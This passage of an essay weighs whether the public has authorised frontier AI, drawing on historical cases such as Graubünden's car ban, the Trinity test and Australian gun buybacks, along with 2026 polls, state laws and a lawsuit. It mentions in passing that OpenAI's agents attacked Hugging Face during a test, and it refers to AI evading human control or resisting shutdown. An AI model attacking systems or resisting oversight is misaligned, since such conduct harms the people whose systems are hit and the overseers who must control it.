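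Congress can still set conditions that the courts allow. Since the 1990s federal law has required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to check a buyer's background. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Four months later the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor of extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online, but the measure failed because it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. About nine in ten Americans supported such checks in polls. Support remains close to consensus, according to Stanford Public Pulse's *Executive Summary*, which draws on nine national surveys from 2022 and 2023.

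Lobbying helps explain the gap between polls and laws. The National Rifle Association grades politicians on their votes, and many of its members will turn against a candidate over gun laws alone. Supporters of stricter laws tend to be less persistent. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted stricter laws on gun sales rose to 66% after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, but fell back to 57% by October.

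The gun lobby has also affected what voters can find out. In 1996 Congress, with the NRA's encouragement, barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The agency largely stopped funding research on guns, and Congress didn't set aside new money for that research until the end of 2019. The NRA also campaigned for the 2005 law that shields gun makers from most lawsuits.

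But the lobby has probably thwarted the public less than the polls suggest. In 2016 Maine and Nevada held referendums on background checks for private gun sales, and supporters outspent opponents in both. Maine rejected the checks with about 52% against, and Nevada approved them by a bare majority. As in Cincinnati, a popular idea lost much of its support once people had to vote on a particular law.

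### Australia after 1996

Australians have no constitutional right to own a gun. On 28 April 1996 a man murdered 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Prime Minister John Howard and the state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register every gun, and require each owner to have a licence and a genuine reason for owning one. Self-defence does not count as a genuine reason. The government bought back about 650,000 guns and paid for them with a temporary tax increase. Judging by polls, around nine in ten Australians approved.

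The states control gun law in Australia, so each parliament had to pass the new rules, and any of them could have refused. Many gun owners objected strongly, and twelve days left little time for public debate. But they had representatives in every parliament and received money for the guns they gave up. This payment comes close to meeting Nozick's principle that those who impose a ban should compensate the people it disadvantages.

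After an attack on a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach killed 15 people on 14 December 2025, Australia's federal government passed a law in January 2026 for another gun buyback. The states and territories were slower to join than in 1996. By late August only two of the eight had agreed, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, and the federal government had offered to pay 75% of the Capital Territory's buyback costs (Xinhua, *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme*, 2026). All eight signed an updated national agreement that restricts gun licences to citizens (Xinhua, *Australian leaders sign agreement to strengthen gun laws*, 2026). New South Wales will pay people for guns above a new limit of four per owner (The Straits Times, *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026).

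Australia and the United States differ most in how easily a majority can change gun laws. An Australian government that wants tighter laws has to persuade the country's other governments, while an American one usually has to persuade 60 senators, and the courts may then strike the law down.

### The first nuclear test

Almost nobody had the chance to refuse the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, because it was secret. Most members of Congress had voted to fund the bomb without knowing what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. The army neither warned nor evacuated the families living within 20 miles of the site in New Mexico. Afterwards it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Residents who later developed cancer could not claim federal compensation until 2025.

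The same small circle decided whether to run the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat and setting off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. They calculated that the hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The report that Häggström quotes, which calls for further work, is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it is weak evidence that the project's leaders ignored a written warning. They did, however, rely on calculations that no outsider had checked when they went ahead.

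Arthur Compton, one of those leaders, was later quoted as saying that they would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, denied there was ever any such chance. If Compton's limit was real, a few men had decided, without giving the public a say, that about 7,000 expected deaths were acceptable (0.000003 × 2.3 billion people).

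Secrecy had a wartime purpose, since a public debate would have informed the enemy. That reason had weakened by July 1945, because Germany, whose bomb programme had prompted the American one, had surrendered in May.

### Scarry's argument and the case for delegation

Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons make the public's consent to war unnecessary. A conventional war needs many people's cooperation. Congress has to declare it under the American Constitution, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers have to fight it. Each soldier can object, desert or refuse to shoot. Scarry reads the Second Amendment as a way of spreading military power across the population so that no ruler can go to war without it. But a president can order a nuclear attack alone, and a few officers can carry it out. She concludes that a country can't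 keep such weapons and remain a democracy.

Her account of conventional war is too flattering. Congress hasn't formally declared war since 1942, and the United States sent conscripts to Vietnam under threat of prison. But opposition from soldiers and the public did help end that war, whereas a nuclear war could be over before anyone had time to protest.

The usual defence of the president's power to order a nuclear strike is that voters have delegated it. Voters know that the person they elect will control nuclear weapons, Congress pays for those weapons every year, and both could change the arrangement. Congress couldn't debate a response to an attack, because a missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. An enemy that believed nobody could order retaliation in time might also be more tempted to attack. Alexander Hamilton had argued in 1788 that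 a government needs a single executive who can act quickly and, when necessary, in secret.

This is a good argument for letting a president answer a nuclear attack. It is a much weaker argument for letting a president start a nuclear war, since there would usually be time to ask Congress. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a law requiring its approval for first use, without success. The argument for delegation also depends on voters being able to take the power back. In November 1982, voters in eight of the nine states that held ballots on the question supported a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, but the results weren't binding and both countries kept building. No version of the argument covers the foreigners whom the weapons would kill, because they never elected the president.

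### Societies that refused or set conditions

Governments have banned some classes of weapons entirely, through treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Armies gave up these weapons fairly easily because they didn't rely on them. Gas drifts with the wind, germs are hard to aim, and the strongest states had nuclear weapons instead. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

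A ban also needs a way to detect violations. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Inspectors under the chemical convention confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

In a referendum held by the government on 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against starting up their country's first nuclear power station, which stood finished and ready at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The result was 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost. But parliament respected the result and within weeks unanimously banned the use of nuclear power. Austria could refuse without losing any of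 its existing electricity supply, because none of it came from nuclear plants. The decision didn't protect Austrians from other countries' reactors, and in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, contaminated large parts of the country.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, set conditions on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research, and some residents and scientists feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. Scientists had discussed these dangers the year before at a conference in Asilomar, California, with minimal public participation, according to The Conversation. The city council held noisy public hearings, asked for a pause in the riskier experiments, and appointed a board of residents to review them. The board included a nurse and a nun, and none of its members did this kind of research.

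The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. It concluded that the research could go ahead under stricter safety rules than the federal government required, and the council made those rules law in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, so the review didn't drive the industry away. But the board had an easier task than most, because it was judging a few laboratories in one city.

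### Authorisation and habituation

Four things, each a matter of degree, separate authorisation from habituation: a real option to refuse, a decision made before people depend on the technology, enough information to judge the risk, and a say for the people exposed to it.

| Decision | Option to refuse | Before dependence | Information | Voice for those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Graubünden, 1900–1925 | Yes | Yes | Good by 1925 | Men only |
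| Speed governors in Cincinnati, 1923 | Yes, but not of cars | Partly | Fair | Adults, not children |
| US car safety law, 1966 | Only of unsafe designs | No | Poor on causes | Through Congress |
| US gun laws | Within constitutional limits | No | Patchy | Yes, but a minority can block changes |
| Australian gun laws, 1996 | Yes | For most people | Fair | Through parliaments |
| Trinity test, 1945 | No | Yes | Secret | None |
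| Nuclear power in Austria, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Fair | Austrian adults |
| DNA research in Cambridge, 1976–77 | Yes | Yes | Good | Residents |

The option to refuse matters most, because a vote with only one possible outcome doesn't authorise anything. But having a say doesn't mean that each person can block the decision. Nearly half of Austria's voters wanted the Zwentendorf plant and didn't get it, but they had a fair chance to win. Cincinnati's children had no such chance and had to rely on adults who might care more about driving than about them.

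A technology that lacks these marks can still be good. Hardly anyone voted on electric lighting, and few people regret it. But defenders of such a technology have to justify its risks by its benefits and safety, since they can't appeal to the public's permission. American cars are an intermediate case. They spread largely because people got used to them, and Congress authorised them, with conditions, only after most families depended on them. In much of this history, people were adapting to something they had never had the chance to refuse, though proponents of the permissive argument treat it as a precedent for consent.

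Deciding early also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change course, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they do, they depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. People in 1900 could not have predicted the suburbs or the death toll that cars would bring.

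Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions easy to reverse. Graubünden did this in 1923, when its voters opened some roads to cars for a limited period, after which the ban returned automatically. People who wanted cars then had to win another vote. In American cities, the people who had to win were those who wanted to restrict cars, and each year there were more drivers to vote against them.

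## Whether the public has authorised AI

The men of Graubünden could vote on cars before their canton depended on them. People have had less time to decide about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within four years more than a billion people were using AI. Some people treat this spread, and elected governments' willingness to allow it, as the public's permission. Others say nobody has ever put the decision to the public.

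### The case that the public has authorised AI

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Politicians can reasonably take such wide use as a sign that people want the technology available, though using a chatbot isn't consent to the risk of a catastrophe.

Voters have also elected governments that promote AI. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. He has since resisted calls to slow development because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Americans who voted for him could have known roughly what his policy would be.

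Legislatures have passed laws on AI too. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
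| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages from August 2024 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |

A legislature that sets conditions on an activity normally means to permit it. A city that inspects restaurants, for example, has already decided to allow them.

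Defenders of the companies can add that inventors in a free society don't need permission to do what the law doesn't forbid. Edison, for example, didn't need public approval to introduce his light bulb. Medicines, airliners and nuclear plants need approval in advance only because legislatures passed laws requiring it. Legislatures could have done the same for AI, and most have chosen not to.

This argument is probably good enough for a chatbot that drafts letters, but it is weaker for a model that might kill people who never use it. The freedom to innovate protects inventors from interference when they mostly risk their own money and their customers' satisfaction, but it has never allowed them to expose strangers to whatever dangers lawmakers haven't yet banned.

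### What the laws leave to the companies

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. A company that publishes its safety framework and reports incidents on time can still decide what to build. New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers and the governor then agreed on a final version without that ban. New York's politicians therefore considered who should decide whether to release a dangerous model, and they left the decision with the developer.

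The EU's law goes further by letting the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The US government has more control over AI releases than its laws suggest. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing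 system in practice.

When a government can stop a model but lets it through, it has made a decision, and that decision is some of the best evidence of authorisation. But Congress never voted for a licensing system. The Information also reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so voters couldn't hold officials to its safety standard.

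All five companies in the November lawsuit are American, but only about one in 24 of the world's people lives in the United States, and the rest have no vote there. Europeans can at least keep a model out of their own market, but that would not protect them from a catastrophe that began in California.

Customers don't have much of a say either. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that everyone AI affects has a right to help govern it. They adapt the planner Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They place consumers who can only fill in a feedback form on the lowest tier. On this account, a billion users have hardly any more control over AI than people who have never tried it.

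### What Americans tell pollsters

The most reliable polls recruit people at random instead of relying on volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes one that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran shortly before the midterm elections. Two others are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

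| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | How much has government done to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |

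The polls produced very similar results, and majorities in both main parties share these views. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

In the Annenberg poll, 63% of people who had used AI many times in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of those who hadn't used it at all. If using AI meant approving of how companies develop it, the share among heavy users should be much lower.

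People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. Many Americans also expect AI to do good. In an early 2026 Annenberg survey, 57% said it would help medical research, and only 16% said it would do harm there.

Few people vote on the issue, either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, because people may say little about a danger they see no way to affect, or may call extinction "likely" without believing it the way they believe ordinary facts about their lives. In either case, politicians have had little reason to fear losing votes over catastrophic risk.

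These answers come from Americans, who are unusually worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere would decide.

### How the wording changes the answer

Advocacy groups make stronger claims. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) says that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Another article on the group's website is titled "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately".

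The best test of these claims comes from the AI Policy Institute, another group that wants AI regulated. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results, along with those of a similar experiment on local data centres.

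| Ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | No AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% of voters to 21% when people could choose safety standards instead. A group could truthfully report either figure as the share of voters who preferred a ban.

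The wording of the standards also made them attractive. They would require guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control or helping people make bioweapons, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that guardrails would do either. A voter who doubted they could work might have chosen the ban. The 66% is good evidence that people prefer safe AI to no new AI, but weaker evidence of what they would choose if they couldn't have safe AI soon.

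In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, yet only 21% preferred a similar ban to standards. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and agreeing with this one didn't require them to give anything up.

Other polls have similar weaknesses:

- **Only one policy on offer.** Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. The question combined two policies, so it can't show how many people wanted both.
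- **A loaded choice.** In the Axios Harris poll of 2025, 77% said that companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The alternative was to rush and risk mistakes, which hardly anyone would recommend.
- **No mention of a cost.** Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. Only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress".
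- **Overlapping majorities.** The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against unsafe AI, found nearly three-quarters of Americans in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. Many people must have supported both, although a pause and slow development are different policies.

People answering polls about AI may not have the same technology in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* looks at why two 2025 polls seemed to disagree. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" and found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, while Pew found far more concern than excitement. Second Raven interviewed 500 people about their answers and concluded that they weren't all judging the same "AI".

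Wording may also explain why polls disagree about which age group is more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But in Annenberg's poll, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The institute used volunteers, so who answered may also account for part of the difference.

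Support for regulation persists through most of these changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. A University of Maryland survey also gave respondents the case against regulation (CISSM, 2025). They were receptive to the argument that rules could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five regulations it tested. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less.

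Public Citizen is right that large majorities want stricter rules, but the claim that they want AI stopped immediately is supported only by polls that don't offer regulation as an alternative. Even a sound majority in a poll can shrink once opponents start to campaign, as it did before the votes on gun background checks in Maine and speed governors in Cincinnati.

### The 2026 elections and the bill to ban superintelligence

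Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. AI was more prominent than in any earlier American election, but according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that campaigned for AI safety did well.

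This is hard to read as a verdict on catastrophic risk. The parties didn't offer voters a clear choice about it, and voters recognised that. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Meanwhile, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so his 2024 victory is now poor evidence that the public supports his AI policy.

The new Congress could give a much clearer answer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body set safety rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill covers much more than its name suggests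 because it also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so it may well fail. But if Congress debated the danger openly and voted to let development continue, the companies would have a better claim to public authorisation than they have now.

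### The lawsuit to stop new models

Four nonprofits are asking a judge to decide instead. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models. Unlike the families and states that have sued over past injuries, the nonprofits mainly aim to prevent future ones.

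The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful or unfair business practice. Swenson reports that they allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. This wording resembles California's definition of a nuisance, such as factory smoke that makes the neighbours ill. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the groups also allege that the companies knew of the danger, and cite the executives' warnings.

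Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The groups therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the companies will probably reply that campaigning about AI is already these groups' normal work.

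The companies did not immediately respond to Swenson's requests for comment. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) described the case five days after it began and mentioned no reply in court and no ruling.

If the plaintiffs won, one judge in San Francisco would be deciding for everyone, and if it is wrong for a few executives to do that, it is not obviously right for a judge to do it. In 1920, the Swiss court that upheld Graubünden's ban on cars said that weighing their benefits against their dangers was not a job for judges. The plaintiffs can answer that a court order is easy to reverse, since legislators who disagreed with it could change the law and let development resume, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

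### Who could authorise a worldwide risk

Häggström thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he says would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who know the subject well. He wrote in August 2025 that the world had neither. He would want this consent even without a danger of extinction, because he expects the companies' success to cause havoc in the labour market and transform the rest of society.

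AI came up in the midterm campaigns, but its catastrophic risks were not central to them. Voters' knowledge of AI is also patchy. The strongest public models come from American companies, yet three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Few elections on any subject have met Häggström's standard. A looser version would require only that the main candidates state a position on the risk and that voters have a real chance to reject it.

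Even a perfect American election would leave out most of the people at risk. Several other bodies might speak for more of them:

| Body | Whom it could speak for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Its own citizens | Foreigners have no vote |
| Treaty | The citizens of every state that joins | Many governments are unelected, and any state can stay out |
| Referendum | Everyone who may vote in it | No worldwide referendum has ever taken place |
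| Citizens' assembly | A cross-section of the population | Its members have no authority over anyone else |

Treaties have the best record of reaching nearly everyone. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But cheap substitutes were on the way, and a country gained little by refusing to join. Companies and governments, by contrast, expect to gain a great deal from staying ahead in AI.

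Britain is attempting a first step. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's members include the United States and China and have about two-thirds of the world's people. But the G20 can't pass binding laws, so a compact would probably be a promise about how to develop AI, and it wouldn't settle whether to take the risk at all.

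In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence from all sides and then make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its ban on abortion. The assembly recommended change, but the authority for it came from a 2018 referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. In 2021 organisers drew 100 people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change, so a worldwide version is possible, but governments were free to ignore it. Mushkani and colleagues call it "participation-washing" when organisers invite people to take part without giving them any power over the decision.

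A workable arrangement might have a global assembly examine the risk, national parliaments vote on its proposals, and a treaty bind the countries that agreed. Some people would still face a risk that their governments had rejected, but far fewer than now.

### Democratic and expert control

Some people would rather leave the decision to those who understand AI. Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares epistocracy with democracy as a way to decide which norms an AI system should follow. That question is narrower than whether to build the system, but many of the arguments apply to both.

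One argument for democracy is that large groups can be wise. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose correctly, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter has a 52% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 48% chance, the majority in the larger group is almost certain to be wrong.

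Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions, and that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. Voters who read the same alarming story are not judging independently, and neither are researchers who trained together and work for the same few companies. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There may be a correct answer to how likely a catastrophe is, but perhaps not to how much risk a society should accept for longer lives or greater wealth.

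Another argument for democracy doesn't depend on voters being wise. The philosopher David Estlund imagines asking a would-be ruler who knows best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her patient which treatment he needs, yet she can't force it on him. Steingrüber and Baum argue that when people are uncertain about what is right, nobody can justify imposing an answer simply by showing that it is correct. A fair political procedure may be able to provide the missing justification. They are cautious about whether it does, and favour a mixture of expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against a monopoly on AI.

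Starr's division of labour seems sensible for the decision to build frontier AI. Experts would estimate the risk, and the public or its representatives would decide whether to accept it. The two jobs overlap, because experts already influence the decision when they choose which dangers to study. Experts' estimates of the risk also differ by orders of magnitude, so voters would have to decide how cautious to be without an agreed figure.

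The public might choose to delegate much of this. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% of adults distrusted the government to regulate it and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). An expert regulator has public authority if elected politicians appoint it and can dismiss it, unlike experts who work for the developers and appoint themselves.

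### The rival-country objection

Trump and many in the industry object that if the United States stops to ask the public's permission, China will develop AI without asking, and Americans will face the same danger and lose their influence over it.

The objection depends on what the rival would do. Suppose an American system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful Chinese one has a 15% chance. If building the American system first would prevent the Chinese one, going ahead lowers the risk from 15% to 10%. But if China builds its system anyway and the risks are independent, going ahead raises the total risk from 15% to 23.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.85). The objection therefore works only if winning the race stops China from finishing. An American system powerful enough to do that would alarm other countries and give China a strong reason to race harder.

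Racing might still bring other advantages, such as better defences against Chinese cyberattacks. A government could weigh these against the added danger, but it would have to make that case to its voters, and polls suggest that many would need persuading. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

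Restraint could also be mutual, with each country promising to stop only for as long as its rivals did. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that countries can break such promises without being seen, but training a frontier model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Hiding the work may become easier if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power. Swenson reports that some heads of AI companies have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. A rule that bound all the companies would remove each one's fear of losing customers to the others.

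At most, the objection gives Americans a reason to authorise a risk, but they can't authorise it on behalf of a farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in the United States or China and would be in danger whichever country won.

### Children and future people

Nearly three in ten people alive are under 18, and almost none of them can vote. They would lose more years of life in a catastrophe than anyone else. Adults regularly make binding decisions for children, for instance about schools and public debt, and lowering the voting age to 16 would still exclude most children. Children can still reasonably demand that the people who decide take their interests seriously.

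Courts have begun to recognise such a claim. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled partly in favour of young people who had challenged the country's climate law. It held that the law left too much of the cutting of emissions until after 2030, when it would severely limit their freedom. The court also said that people not yet born have no constitutional rights of their own, although the state has a duty to protect the conditions in which they will live.

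Future people are harder to include because nobody can ask them, and which of them will exist depends on what people do now. If a society chooses a risky technology, different couples will meet and different children will be born, so those children can't easily complain that another choice would have been better for them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If humanity went extinct, the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist to complain. Some philosophers conclude that extinction wrongs none of them, while others think the loss of every future generation would be the worst thing about it.

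Governments can appoint someone to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't block them. A similar official could question an AI company's plans in public. But no official could claim to have the consent of future people, and some future people might have wanted the risk taken for the cures and wealth that AI could bring.

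Democracies can bind children partly because the children can later change the law. Swiss voters who grew up under Graubünden's ban on cars could vote to end it, and Austria could still decide to allow nuclear power. If a generation permanently lost control to AI, its children could not vote to reverse that.
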